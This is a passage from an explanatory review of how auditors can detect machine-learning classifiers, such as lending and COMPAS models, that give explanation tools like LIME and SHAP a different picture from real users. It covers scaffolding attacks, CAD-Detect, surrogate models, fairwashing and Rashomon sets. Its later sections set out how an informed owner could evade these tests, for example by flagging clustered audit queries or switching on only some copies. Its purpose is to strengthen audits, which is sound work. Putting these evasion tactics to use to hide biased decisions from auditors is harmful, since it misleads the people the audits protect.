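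*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) did this with CTGAN, a neural network that learns to generate realistic table records. LIME with CTGAN's copies exposed the biased model more often than ordinary LIME on every dataset. The success rate was above 99 per cent on one dataset, about 60 per cent on another, and between 2 and 49 per cent on the third, depending on how many of the top-ranked features counted as a hit. Filtering out low-quality copies raised the range on the third dataset to between 7 and 96 per cent, which suggests that the auditor should compare the top two or three features and not just the first. If the realistic copies also fail to bring out the sensitive feature, both explanations name the harmless one, and the comparison wrongly clears the model.

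Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja put realistic copies into both LIME and SHAP, and also made the comparison on models without a switch. They measured the average change in the attributions for four types of classifier on the three usual datasets. SHAP's attributions hardly changed, but LIME's changed considerably, which they attribute to its local linear fit, because a small change in the inputs can shift that fit a lot.

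With realistic copies, LIME was harder to fool than SHAP, at least on COMPAS and German Credit, so a before-and-after comparison with LIME should find more gamed models. But LIME's explanations will also change more when the model is honest. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found a possible way around this trade-off in IME, an older explainer that estimates Shapley values by averaging the model's answers directly, without a linear fit. IME was the hardest to fool even with its ordinary copies, and its explanations of honest models barely changed with realistic ones.

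### CAD-Defend as a before-and-after test

An auditor can also change the copies by discarding the suspicious ones. Carmichael and Scheirer designed CAD-Defend to repair explanations, but it can also serve as a check if the auditor compares the explanations from before and after the repair.

1. The auditor runs the explainer as usual and notes the rank of the sensitive feature.
2. KNN-CAD scores the model's answer to each copy, and CAD-Defend discards the copies with abnormal answers.
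3. CAD-Defend generates and scores new copies until it has the full number again.
4. The explainer runs on the copies that remain, and the auditor compares the two rankings.

The published settings list a cut-off of 0.75 for this step, although the method is described as setting it from the scores of real records. At 0.75, an answer is kept only if the neighbours with the other decision are at least three times as far away as those with the same decision, which is a strict rule when the neighbours' decisions are mixed.

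The repair worked on COMPAS. Race, which had disappeared from the top of the explanations, returned to the top three features with both LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer also computed a ranking score, which rises when the explainer ranks the features the model uses above the others. Even a good explanation scores well below 1, partly because the explainer has to put the unused features in some order, so the honest models' scores serve as the benchmark. The table gives the score before and after CAD-Defend.

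| Explainer | Dataset | No switch | Switch, one harmless feature | Switch, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.31 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.27 | – |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.31 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.24 → 0.26 |
| SHAP | German Credit | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.12 → 0.27 | – |
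| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.08 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.30 |

The score rises for every scaffolded model. With LIME, it rises for no honest model, so the size of the change separates the two groups. This does not work with SHAP, because the honest model on Communities and Crime gains 0.12, as much as one of the scaffolded models on the same data, and the scaffolded COMPAS models gain only 0.02 and 0.04. CAD-Detect showed the opposite pattern, with a much wider margin on SHAP's queries than on LIME's.

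An auditor could not compute this score, because it requires knowing which features the model uses. Here it measures how far the explanations moved. Carmichael and Scheirer also report that CAD-Defend left the attributions for honest models almost unchanged, with an average squared difference of 0.00 in all six cases. But that average covers every feature, so it can hide a large change in one of them. In a dataset with 100 features, a change of 0.5 in the attribution for race alone would add only 0.0025, which rounds to 0.00.

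CAD-Defend did not always return race to the top. On Communities and Crime, with one random column, it raised race to second place in LIME's explanations. An auditor who looked only at the top feature would have missed this change.

CAD-Defend can also shift the explanation of an honest model. KNN-CAD scores as abnormal some refusals by the honest lender with the one-third repayment rule, so CAD-Defend would discard those copies. Those refusals were the evidence that the loan share mattered, so without them the loan share would drop in the ranking.

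### Honest explainers disagree too

Different explainers often give different reasons for the same decision even when nobody has tampered with the model. This is the main objection to treating such differences as a sign of gaming, and the evidence for it is strong.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, and 21 of them had often met such disagreements. Most cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the attributions themselves, because LIME and SHAP put them on different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

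$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. If LIME ranks the top features as income, savings and gender, and SHAP ranks them as savings, income and gender, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is one third.

They applied the measures to six explainers, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on ordinary models trained to be accurate, using datasets that included COMPAS and German Credit. They raised the number of copies until the explanations settled, so random noise cannot account for much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite order for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features. Neural networks produced similar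 or stronger disagreement compared with logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

Agreement between explainers depends heavily on the type of data. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95 per cent of their top features and gave 85 per cent the same rank. On news text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. An auditor who treated disagreement as suspicious would flag most text classifiers but few image classifiers.

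Random noise also changes explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran LIME twice on the same model with different seeds, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical. Auditors can measure this part of the baseline by repeating each explanation several times.

Data scientists rarely treat a disagreement between explanation tools as a warning. Krishna's group asked 14 people who had met the problem in their own work how they resolved it. Half relied on a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite tool, and another 36 per cent had no method. An auditor with the same habits could see SHAP rank race first and LIME rank a random column first, then report the result from whichever tool they preferred.

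### How the baseline sets the threshold

A shift in rank therefore counts as evidence only if it is larger than the shifts honest models produce. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared explainers on honest models built from decision trees and found notable differences in the size and sign of the attributions. An auditor would have to measure how large such differences usually are before setting a threshold. Suppose that, for honest models trained on loan data with 23 features, LIME and SHAP share six of their top ten features. Two random lists of ten features would share between four and five on average.

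Suppose an auditor checks 200 refusals for which SHAP places gender in its top ten. If gender behaves like the average feature, LIME will leave it out of its top ten in about 80 of them, even without any deception. If the 200 cases were independent, that count would have a standard deviation of about 7, so the auditor might flag the model if the count reaches 95.

Suppose the lender uses a switch that fools LIME completely but does not affect SHAP. LIME ranks the loan share first and places gender at random among the other 22 positions, 13 of which are outside the top ten. LIME then leaves gender out of the top ten in about 118 of the 200 cases, well above the threshold. But if the switch operates on only a third of the refusals, the expected count is 93, too few to trigger the alarm.

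The real threshold would have to be higher than 95, because a model's decisions are not independent and one unusual feature of the model can affect them all. The honest rate also varies from model to model. Ayad and colleagues found that attributions are sensitive to properties of the data, so a baseline measured on one dataset may not fit another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust during training, so two honest lenders with equally accurate models could have quite different baselines.

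The comparison is easier when the hidden rule depends mostly on one feature. If a model openly uses only the sensitive feature, both tools rank that feature first, so the baseline rate of change in the top place is close to zero. If a model weighs gender alongside income, savings and employment, gender may fall in the middle of both lists, where rankings are least stable.

### No measured false alarm rate

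None of these studies measured how often a shift in rank would lead an auditor to accuse an honest owner. Carmichael and Scheirer counted false positives for CAD-Detect but not for a comparison of explanations before and after CAD-Defend. Chauhan and colleagues tested whether their combined explainer would find race in a biased model but did not test it on a fair one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja came closest by comparing honest models, but they reported an average change in attributions and set no threshold.

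Krishna and colleagues measured how much explainers disagree on unmanipulated models, but they included no scaffolded models, so their data cannot show whether manipulation produces larger shifts than ordinary disagreement does. A proper test would run both kinds of model through the same two sampling schemes, using unmanipulated models that combine many features, as commercial models do.

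## Can a reference model show what the attributions should have been?

An auditor who compares two explanations of one model has no standard for how much they should differ. A reference model can provide one. The auditor trains this model, so nobody has designed it to answer explanation tools differently from real users, and its attributions show what an explainer returns when a model treats all queries the same way.

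An auditor can train a reference model on real outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid. Its attributions then show which features help predict repayment. The auditor can instead use a surrogate, a reference model trained on the audited model's logged decisions about real people. Its attributions show which features account for those decisions. An auditor who suspects that a model answers explanation tools differently from real users needs a surrogate above all, because a scaffolded model gives its biased answers to real people, and the log records those answers.

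### A surrogate of the lender's decisions

Suppose the auditor has 2,000 past applications to the lender from the earlier example and the decision on each, and half of the applications are from women. The check takes four steps.

1. The auditor trains a model on 1,500 of the records to predict the lender's decision from the 25 features, and confirms on the other 500 that it predicts well.
2. For a woman whom the lender refused, the auditor makes KernelSHAP's altered copies, sends them to the surrogate and computes the attributions.
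3. The auditor sends the same copies to the lender's interface and computes the attributions again.
4. The auditor compares the two lists.

The surrogate has learned that this lender refuses women and accepts men. It has no detector, so it applies that rule to the copies too. For a refused woman with a high loan share, the surrogate yields 0.50 for gender and 0 for the loan share, while the lender's interface yields 0 for gender and 0.50 for the loan share. The surrogate and the interface received the same copies, so the tool's sampling cannot explain the difference.

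Real logs will be less clean. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP followed the biased rule on only 80 per cent of the real German Credit records. If the harmless model disagrees with the biased one half the time, the detector must have sent about 40 per cent of real applicants to the harmless model by mistake. If those mistakes fell at random, a surrogate that estimates refusal rates from such a log would still rank gender first for this woman, with an attribution of 0.30 against 0.20 for the loan share.

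The auditor can also test the reason the interface gives against the log. If the loan share decided applications, a rule that refuses everyone with a high share would reproduce the logged decisions. For the lender with a perfect detector, this rule reproduces only half of them.

A surrogate can also mislead, because it learns only from real applicants and must extrapolate to unusual ones. The honest lender with the one-third repayment rule has almost no real applicants above its limit. A surrogate trained on its log would learn to approve almost everyone and give the loan share almost no weight, while the lender's answers to the copies would give it a lot. The direction of this mismatch helps distinguish it from hidden discrimination, where a feature matters in the log but not in the answers given through the interface.

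None of this works if the owner can edit the log before handing it over.

### How well a surrogate recovers a known rule

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained both kinds of reference model side by side. They sent no queries to the audited model. They needed only a dataset with its risk scores, the true outcomes and some of the features. One model learned to reproduce the scores and the other to predict the outcomes. Both were transparent, because each added up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features:

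$$g(\hat y)=\beta+\sum_{i} c_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, $\beta$ is a constant, $c_i$ is the curve for feature $i$, $c_{ij}$ is the surface for a pair of features, and $g$ sets the scale of the output. Because the contributions are additive, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for race from the other's and put a confidence interval around the difference.

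They checked the method on two scoring rules whose inputs they knew. The first estimates the chance that a person stopped by the New York police carries a weapon, adding three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 scored records with 40 features, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

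In the Chicago data, the model trained on outcomes gave weight to the eight unused features. An auditor who had compared the police score only with that model would have seen a mismatch on race and sex, although the score apparently used neither. A model trained to predict outcomes uses any feature that improves its predictions, including features that a fair model should leave out.

Outcome data can also be missing where the auditor needs them. The lender in the example refused every woman, so its files cannot show whether any of them would have repaid. The auditor would have to get repayment records from another lender.

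On COMPAS, the surrogate rated African American defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues list several explanations that involve no deceit. The group may be rare in the data, as with defendants over 70, who made up 0.5 per cent of the records. The audited model may be simpler than the reference model, or its makers may have deliberately kept it crude for extreme values. Or it may use features that the auditor doesn't have.

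They offer a test for missing features. If the audited model relies on a missing feature that also helps to predict the outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model will tend to make errors on the same people, so their errors will be positively correlated. The test suggested that the public COMPAS data lack at least one important feature. A missing feature could also defeat the check on the lender. If the log has no column for gender, the surrogate will spread gender's influence over the features correlated with it.

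These experiments predate the scaffolding attack, and none of them included a model with a known switch.

### Thirty-five networks as a yardstick

A single surrogate gives the auditor one list of expected attributions but doesn't show how much an honest model might depart from it. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020; conference version 2022) used many surrogates to measure that spread. In its setting, the model's owner returns an explanation with each decision and may doctor it first, so the auditor does not run the explainer.

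The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients inside a neural network to score parts of the input. Grad-CAM is best known for images, but here it scored the words in texts. One set of networks sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into seven fields. Schneider and colleagues doctored the explanations in two ways. Under omission, they set the scores of chosen words to zero, as a model's owner might do with words about gender or race. Under noise, they multiplied every score by a random factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$, which disguises how the model works.

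People were poor judges of verdicts shown with highlighted supporting words. In a user study with usable responses from 140 participants, readers saw film reviews with either the model's verdict or the opposite one, and the words supporting that verdict were highlighted. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.74 for the model's verdicts and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

A trained detector did better. This neural network received the text, the explanation and the decision, and learned from examples that the experimenters had labelled as honest or deceptive. Its accuracy rarely passed 60 per cent for the slightest manipulation but exceeded 90 per cent once the manipulation was strong enough, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Mislabelled training examples lowered the accuracy, though it often stayed above chance even when 32 per cent of the labels were wrong. An auditor will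 seldom have labelled examples, because labelling an explanation as deceptive requires knowing how the model decided.

Their ConsistencyChecker needs no labelled explanations.

1. It trains 35 networks on the texts and the owner's reported decisions. The networks differ in their number of layers and other settings, and some see only a third or a half of the training data.
2. It runs Grad-CAM on each network and averages the score of every word in every text.
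3. It measures how far each network's scores lie from that average, and how far the owner's explanations lie from it.
4. It flags the owner if its distance would be very unlikely given the spread among the 35.

On the film reviews, this test reliably caught noise at $k=0.8$ but missed some weaker noise. It caught even small omissions. A rival test, which checked whether a classifier could reproduce the owner's decisions from its explanations, did much worse on omissions. On the abstracts, which are harder to classify, the noise had to be somewhat stronger for the test to catch it.

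Schneider and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simple inequality. Let $a_i$ be the true score of a word and $m_i$ the average score among the reference networks. Noise is hard to detect when

$$\sum_i (a_i-m_i)^2 \;\gg\; \frac{k^2}{3}\sum_i a_i^2 .$$

The left side is the ordinary disagreement between honest models, and the right side is the distortion the owner adds. At $k=0.8$ the distortion equals an error of about 46 per cent of each word's score. The same comparison applies when the owner omits features. Because the errors are squared, hiding one feature with a score of $2m$ adds twice as much distortion as hiding two features with a score of $m$ each, so a lender that relies on gender alone is easier to catch than one that spreads the same bias over several features related to gender.

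An auditor who rebuilds the test should not copy the printed formula for the spread. It divides by the number of networks outside the square root, which makes the spread about six times too small. With a cut-off of 0.05 and distances that follow a bell curve, the test would then flag roughly three in four honest models. The error is probably a misprint, since the test missed mild deception in the published results.

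The reference networks also have to resemble the owner's. The test worked better when they differed only in training data than when they also differed in architecture. Schneider and colleagues conclude that unsupervised tests catch only severe deception unless the auditor knows the architecture in some detail.

They also prove that some lies cannot be detected from decisions and explanations alone. If a model calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and gives matching reasons, only someone who knows what a cat looks like can detect the lie. It is easier to prove that an explanation omits a feature. If two inputs differ only in one feature and receive different decisions, that feature must matter, even if the explanation leaves it out. For the lender, the auditor would look for two applications identical except for gender. Such pairs rarely occur in a log, but the auditor could create them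 by changing the gender on a real application. A single change often leaves the record looking real, which makes it harder for the owner's detector to catch.

### When the owner builds the surrogate

The surrogate protects the auditor only if the auditor trains it. In some proposed audits, when people complain about a company's decisions, the company must supply a simple model that explains how it treated them. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can search among simple models for one that matches its decisions closely but looks much fairer. The paper coined the term fairwashing for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

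Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that checking fidelity doesn't protect against misleading explanations. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the explanation model and the real model give the same decision. On four datasets, they built explanation models that were at least 50 per cent less unfair than the models they were supposed to explain. Fidelity was still at least 81 per cent on COMPAS, 90 per cent on credit card defaults, 92 per cent on census incomes and 96 per cent on bank marketing, only slightly lower than for honest explanation models.

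A doctored explanation can fit more than just the people who complained. Aïvodji and colleagues tested such explanations on people the company had not seen when it built them, and found almost the same balance between fidelity and apparent fairness. The explanations also fit other models. One that matched a neural network on 95 per cent of the census records matched three other types of model, trained for the same task, on 93 to 95 per cent. A company could therefore update its model and reuse the old misleading explanation without a drop in fidelity that would expose it.

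They propose measuring the risk of fairwashing instead. For a chosen level of fidelity, an auditor computes the least and most unfair explanation models that reach it. If even the fairest one is nearly as unfair as the real model, the company has little room to fairwash. If the range includes explanations with almost no unfairness, an explanation that looks fair is very weak evidence that the real model is fair. The range was wider on the census data than on COMPAS, which agrees with their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

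### Comparing the errors for each group

In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) looked for a sign of fairwashing that appears at any level of fidelity. An explanation that makes a biased model look fair has to be wrong in opposite directions for the two groups. Suppose a lender with a milder bias approves 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The honest explanation and the fairwashed one below match its decisions about equally often.

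| | Lender | Honest explanation | Fairwashed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved, of 100 | 70 | 64 | 59 |
| Women approved, of 100 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| Fidelity | – | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| Share of the lender's approvals that it also approves (men / women) | – | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Share of the lender's refusals that it approves (men / women) | – | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| Divergence between the groups | – | 0.00 | 0.21 |

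The honest explanation makes the same kinds of error for men and women. The fairwashed one turns down men whom the lender approved and approves women whom it refused. The test, FRAUD-Detect, collects the explanation's four error and success rates for each group into lists $C_0$ and $C_1$ and measures how far apart the lists are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(C_0,C_1)=\sum_{j=1}^{4} C_{0,j}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,j}}{C_{1,j}} .$$

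A value above a threshold counts as fairwashing. The auditor needs the company's decisions on the people who complained and must be able to query the explanation model, but doesn't need access to the company's real model.

The honest explanation in the table also understates the bias, with a gap of 0.14 between men and women where the lender's is 0.20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If an explanation makes equal errors on both groups, it still shrinks the gap by

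$$\Delta=\Delta_B\,(1+F^+-T^+),$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the real gap, $T^+$ the share of approvals it reproduces and $F^+$ the share of refusals it turns into approvals. For the honest explanation this gives about 0.06. The threshold therefore has to leave room for accidental fairwashing.

The experiments covered four types of black-box model on COMPAS, census and bank marketing data. On COMPAS, halving the apparent gap in a decision tree that explained a random forest quadrupled the divergence. In another experiment, the company knew about the test and could search for the fairest explanation that would pass. For one COMPAS model with a real gap of 0.214, it found an explanation with no gap when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107.

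The test is robust to an informed adversary, as Shamsabadi and colleagues claim, only at strict thresholds, which also flag nearly honest explanations. For the same type of model and explanation on COMPAS, the average divergence was already 0.10 at 5 per cent fairwashing and reached 0.16 at 50 per cent. On the bank marketing data, it rose only from 0.033 to 0.036. An auditor would have to set a different threshold for each dataset, and on some datasets no threshold would reliably separate nearly honest explanations from heavily fairwashed ones.

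FRAUD-Detect requires one explanation model that covers everybody, whereas LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time. An auditor could adapt it to test for a suspected switch by training a simple model on the interface's answers to the copies, then comparing that model's errors on men's logged decisions with its errors on women's. Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test this use.

### Equally good models can have different reasons

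All these comparisons rest on an assumption that an honest model would have attributions close to the reference model's. It need not. If income and savings rise and fall together among applicants, one lender's model may rely on income and another's on savings, and both may predict repayment equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes this as the Rashomon effect, in which models make similar predictions but give the features different importance. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is small enough:

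$$\mathcal R(\mathcal H,\epsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal H : \hat L(h)\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the family of models under consideration, $\hat L(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the data and $\epsilon$ is the largest error the auditor will accept.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, demonstrated the effect on artificial data in which two features played exactly symmetrical roles. They trained five neural networks of the same design, and all predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 on a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91. SHAP ranked one symmetrical feature higher in four networks and the other higher in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error. An auditor who had trained only the fifth would have found a mismatch with each of the other four, though none had been built to hide anything.

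Averaging the five networks does not solve the problem, because it ranks one symmetrical feature above the other and loses the fifth network's equally valid ranking. Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only statements that hold for every good model. In their example, all five networks ranked both symmetrical features above the other two, so the auditor may rely on that but must leave the order of the top pair open.

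The disagreement matters less for a surrogate than for a model trained on outcomes, since the surrogate has to reproduce particular decisions, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose job type reveals an applicant's gender 95 per cent of the time. A surrogate could ignore gender, rely on job type, and still match 95 per cent of the biased lender's decisions. Its attribution for gender would be zero, the same as the lender's interface gives.

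### Testing whether the audited model lies outside the range

An auditor can train many reference models and check whether the audited model's attributions fall outside the range of theirs. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes several methods that compute a feature's importance for each model in a Rashomon set and report the range. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that using a set of models instead of one can bring the auditor closer to the true attributions.

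For the lender, the auditor would train surrogates of several types, keep those that match at least 95 per cent of the held-out decisions, and record the attribution each gives to gender. If these attributions range from 0.38 to 0.50 and the interface gives 0, no faithful surrogate supports the interface's explanation. If job type can stand in for gender, however, the range will extend down to 0 and include the interface's value. The auditor can then add the attributions of the two features. A surrogate may split the influence between them in any proportion, but the total should stay near 0.50, whereas the interface gives 0 for both.

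The number of reference models limits how strong the evidence can be. If an honest lender's model were one more draw from the same population as 35 reference models, its attribution for gender would be the lowest of the 36 about 3 per cent of the time. That is a reasonable false alarm rate for one feature that the auditor chose beforehand. An auditor who checked both ends of the range for all 25 features would expect one or two to fall outside even if the lender were honest. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent across all 25, the auditor would need about 1,000 reference models.

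A few dozen models may also understate the true range. Laberge and colleagues point out that independently trained networks cover only part of the Rashomon set, and that computing the whole set is intractable except for linear models with squared error. A range that is too narrow makes honest owners look deceptive, but widening it can hide real deception. Schneider and colleagues found that deception was harder to detect when the reference networks were more varied.

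The calculation also assumes that the auditor's models resemble the one an honest lender would have built. A real lender may have trained on more customers, more years of data, or features the auditor doesn't have. If the audited model falls outside the range, the auditor can ask the lender for an innocent reason, then test it by retraining the reference models with the extra feature or data and checking whether the range now includes the audited model.

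## What happens when the owner knows the test?

The tests described so far work best against an owner who has not prepared for them. But Carmichael and Scheirer have published their method and code, so a lender hiding a biased model can study both. How much the lender gains depends on which of the tests' assumptions it breaks. Some evasions require it to give up a good part of the bias it wanted to keep, while others require almost no reduction.

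### Realistic copies make the switch expensive

An auditor who compares explanations made with far and near copies assumes that the owner's detector misses the near copies. An owner who expects this can train the detector on near copies too. But near copies resemble real applications, so the detector will misclassify more real applications as copies and send them to the harmless model.

Carmichael and Scheirer measured both sides of this trade-off when they rebuilt the 2020 attack. Against LIME, whose copies lie far from real records, the owner's detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on every dataset, and the scaffolded models made the same decision as the biased rule on at least 99 per cent of real records. Against SHAP, the detector's balanced accuracy was only 0.71 to 0.85, and on German Credit the scaffolded models matched the biased rule on 83 per cent of real records.

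These averages allow a rough estimate of how often the switch goes wrong in each direction. Let $m$ be the share of real records that the detector wrongly sends to the harmless model, and $c$ the share of copies that it catches. Balanced accuracy $B$ is the average of $1-m$ and $c$, so

$$c-m=2B-1.$$

The harmless and biased models give different answers on about half of the records. The share of misrouted records, $m$, is therefore about twice the share of real decisions that don't follow the biased rule. The last two columns of the table follow from this estimate.

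| Explainer and dataset | Real decisions that match the biased rule | Balanced accuracy | Real records misrouted (estimate) | Copies caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all three datasets | 99–100% | 0.99 | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| SHAP, COMPAS, one harmless feature | 93% | 0.82 | 14% | 78% |
| SHAP, COMPAS, two harmless features | 91% | 0.82 | 18% | 82% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 83% | 0.71 | 34% | 76% |
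| SHAP, Communities and Crime, one harmless feature | 97% | 0.85 | 6% | 76% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime, two harmless features | 99% | 0.85 | 2% | 72% |

On German Credit, about a third of real applicants go to the harmless model. If that model refuses half of them, the lender refuses 83 per cent of women and 17 per cent of men, instead of all women and no men. The gap between the groups shrinks by a third, and about a quarter of the copies still reach the biased model. A simple count of refusals by gender could still expose the remaining discrimination.

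A real bank would probably lose less, because a detector trained on millions of applications should be more accurate than one trained on the 1,000 records in German Credit. The loss also depends on how well the owner builds the switch. On Communities and Crime, a better switch matched the biased rule 97 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the original 2020 switch.

However much data or skill the owner has, $c-m$ cannot exceed the total variation distance between the copies and the real inputs. This distance is 0 when the two have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. If an auditor could make copies that nobody could tell from real applications, $c$ would equal $m$, so the owner would have to send half of its applicants to the harmless model to send half of the copies there.

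Realistic copies also make the auditor's own scores more reliable. For honest models, KNN-CAD's scores of single answers ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 with SHAP's more realistic copies and from 0.78 to 0.93 with LIME's, where 1 is ideal. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that copies close to the real data make it easier for the auditor to model normal answers but harder for the owner to train a detector.

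### Hiding less lowers the score

CAD-Detect assumes that the harmless model's answers contradict the answers to similar real applicants often enough to pull down the average score. An owner can break this assumption by using the harmless model on fewer copies, but then the owner hides less.

The lender in the earlier example refused a woman because of her gender, and she also has a high loan share. If the owner sends a random fraction $c$ of the copies to the harmless model, SHAP gives gender about $0.50(1-c)$ and the loan share about $0.50c$. In the ideal case, where an honest model has a gap of 0 and all neighbours agree, CAD-Detect measures a gap of about $0.5c$. Hiding a tenth of gender's attribution therefore adds 0.05 to the gap. With a threshold of 0.12, the owner can send at most 24 per cent of the copies to the harmless model, which leaves gender with an attribution of 0.38 and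 the loan share with 0.12. To push gender out of first place, the owner has to send more than half of the copies there, which produces a gap of more than 0.25.

The published gaps give the owner more room to evade the test. On German Credit with SHAP, the gap was −0.05 for the honest model and 0.12 for the scaffolded one, whose detector caught about three-quarters of the copies. If the gap rises linearly from −0.05 with the share of copies caught, a detector that caught half of them would produce a gap of about 0.06. A threshold of 0.05 would catch that switch, but one of 0.12 would miss it. Both thresholds lie in the range that separated the published SHAP models, so an auditor who expects a cautious owner should prefer the lower one, at the risk of accusing more honest lenders.

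The trade-off is much weaker when the model weighs many features and the auditor reads only the ranking. Suppose gender accounts for 0.12 of a refusal and the loan share for 0.10. Switching on 4 per cent of the copies is enough to put the loan share first. This adds only about 0.02 to the gap and lowers gender's attribution only to about 0.115. An auditor who reports only the top feature would name the loan share as the main reason, but one who compares the sizes would see that gender counts for almost as much.

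An owner could also pick a harmless model whose answers rarely differ from the biased model's, and KNN-CAD would then classify those answers as normal. However, a model that refuses nearly the same people must rely on features closely tied to gender, such as job type in some datasets. Those features would rank highest in the explanation, and they would also be awkward reasons for the owner to give.

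Whether an owner gains by using the switch only some of the time depends on who chooses the cases. If the auditor explains 200 refusals picked at random and the lender falsifies a tenth of the explanations, gender still ranks first in about 180. If the auditor explains only the refusals of people who complained, and the lender knows their names, the lender can falsify only those, which would barely change the average score over a large audit. An auditor can guard against this by mixing the complaints with randomly chosen refusals and scoring the copies of each complainant's application separately.

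### Queries that give the audit away

The detector in the 2020 attack judges each input on its own. Carmichael and Scheirer note that an owner could instead look for runs of similar queries and answer all of them with the harmless model. This would catch even a perfectly realistic copy, because of the similar queries around it, and would misroute few real applicants.

They argue for mixing copies of different records but do not test this remedy. It should defeat an owner who looks only at the last few queries, but an owner who keeps a month of queries can still search them for a cluster of 5,000 near-identical applications, whatever order they arrived in.

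An auditor may be able to show that a model treats copies differently even when its owner knows the test, but be unable to get a true explanation of any single decision. CAD-Detect needs about 1,000 copies, which could come from 1,000 different people, one each, over several weeks, so that no cluster would form. LIME, however, needs thousands of copies of the same application to explain one refusal.

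### Keeping the sampling method secret

The auditor can also change how it makes the copies, or decline to disclose its method in advance. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists several methods that resist the 2020 attack. They include Neighborhood SHAP, data generators, a method that replaces values with "knockoffs" (artificial values that keep the statistical links between features), and an explainer that obeys constraints on which copies are allowed.

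These methods have drawbacks. Carmichael and Scheirer write that it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the properties that make SHAP attractive, or how its explanations compare in quality with ordinary SHAP's. CLIME, a constrained version of LIME, needs an expert to write the constraints by hand and works only on discrete data. EMaP, which moves records only in directions that preserve the shape of the data, also helped against the attack.

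If the owner knows the possible methods but not which one the auditor will use, it has to train its detector on all of them to be safe. The detector is then limited by the most realistic method, whose copies are the hardest to tell from real applicants. If the owner prepares for only three of four methods, an auditor with enough queries can run all four and see one explanation that disagrees with the rest. An auditor who can run only one method per audit should pick it at random each time, which gives about a 76 per cent chance of using the unprepared method at least once in five audits.

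Secrecy also creates problems for the auditor. A company accused on the basis of a secret method cannot check the result, and a court may be reluctant to accept it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the list of methods, keep only the random draw secret, and reveal it after the audit so that others can repeat the calculation.

The survey reports that these methods succeeded against the 2020 attack, but it is still unclear whether they would stop an owner who trained a detector on the copies they generate. The trade-off described above suggests that such an owner would have to accept more mistakes on real applicants, but how many more would need to be measured for each method.

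### CAD-Detect against an owner who trains to pass it

As of August 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of CAD-Detect against an owner who optimises a model to keep its score low. The closest work is by Kumar and Kasyap, who ran CAD-Detect on scaffolded models and on doctored networks without a switch. All the networks without a switch passed, including one designed to hide its reliance on certain features from explainers, which had gaps below 0.01 on all four datasets.

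This result shows what the test covers more than how strong it is. CAD-Detect also passed a network with an ordinary, unconcealed backdoor, which makes the network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. A model that treats real records and copies alike will pass, however bad the basis for its answers. CAD-Detect's score played no part in training the evasive network, so the experiment does not show how low an owner could push the score of a model that does treat them differently.

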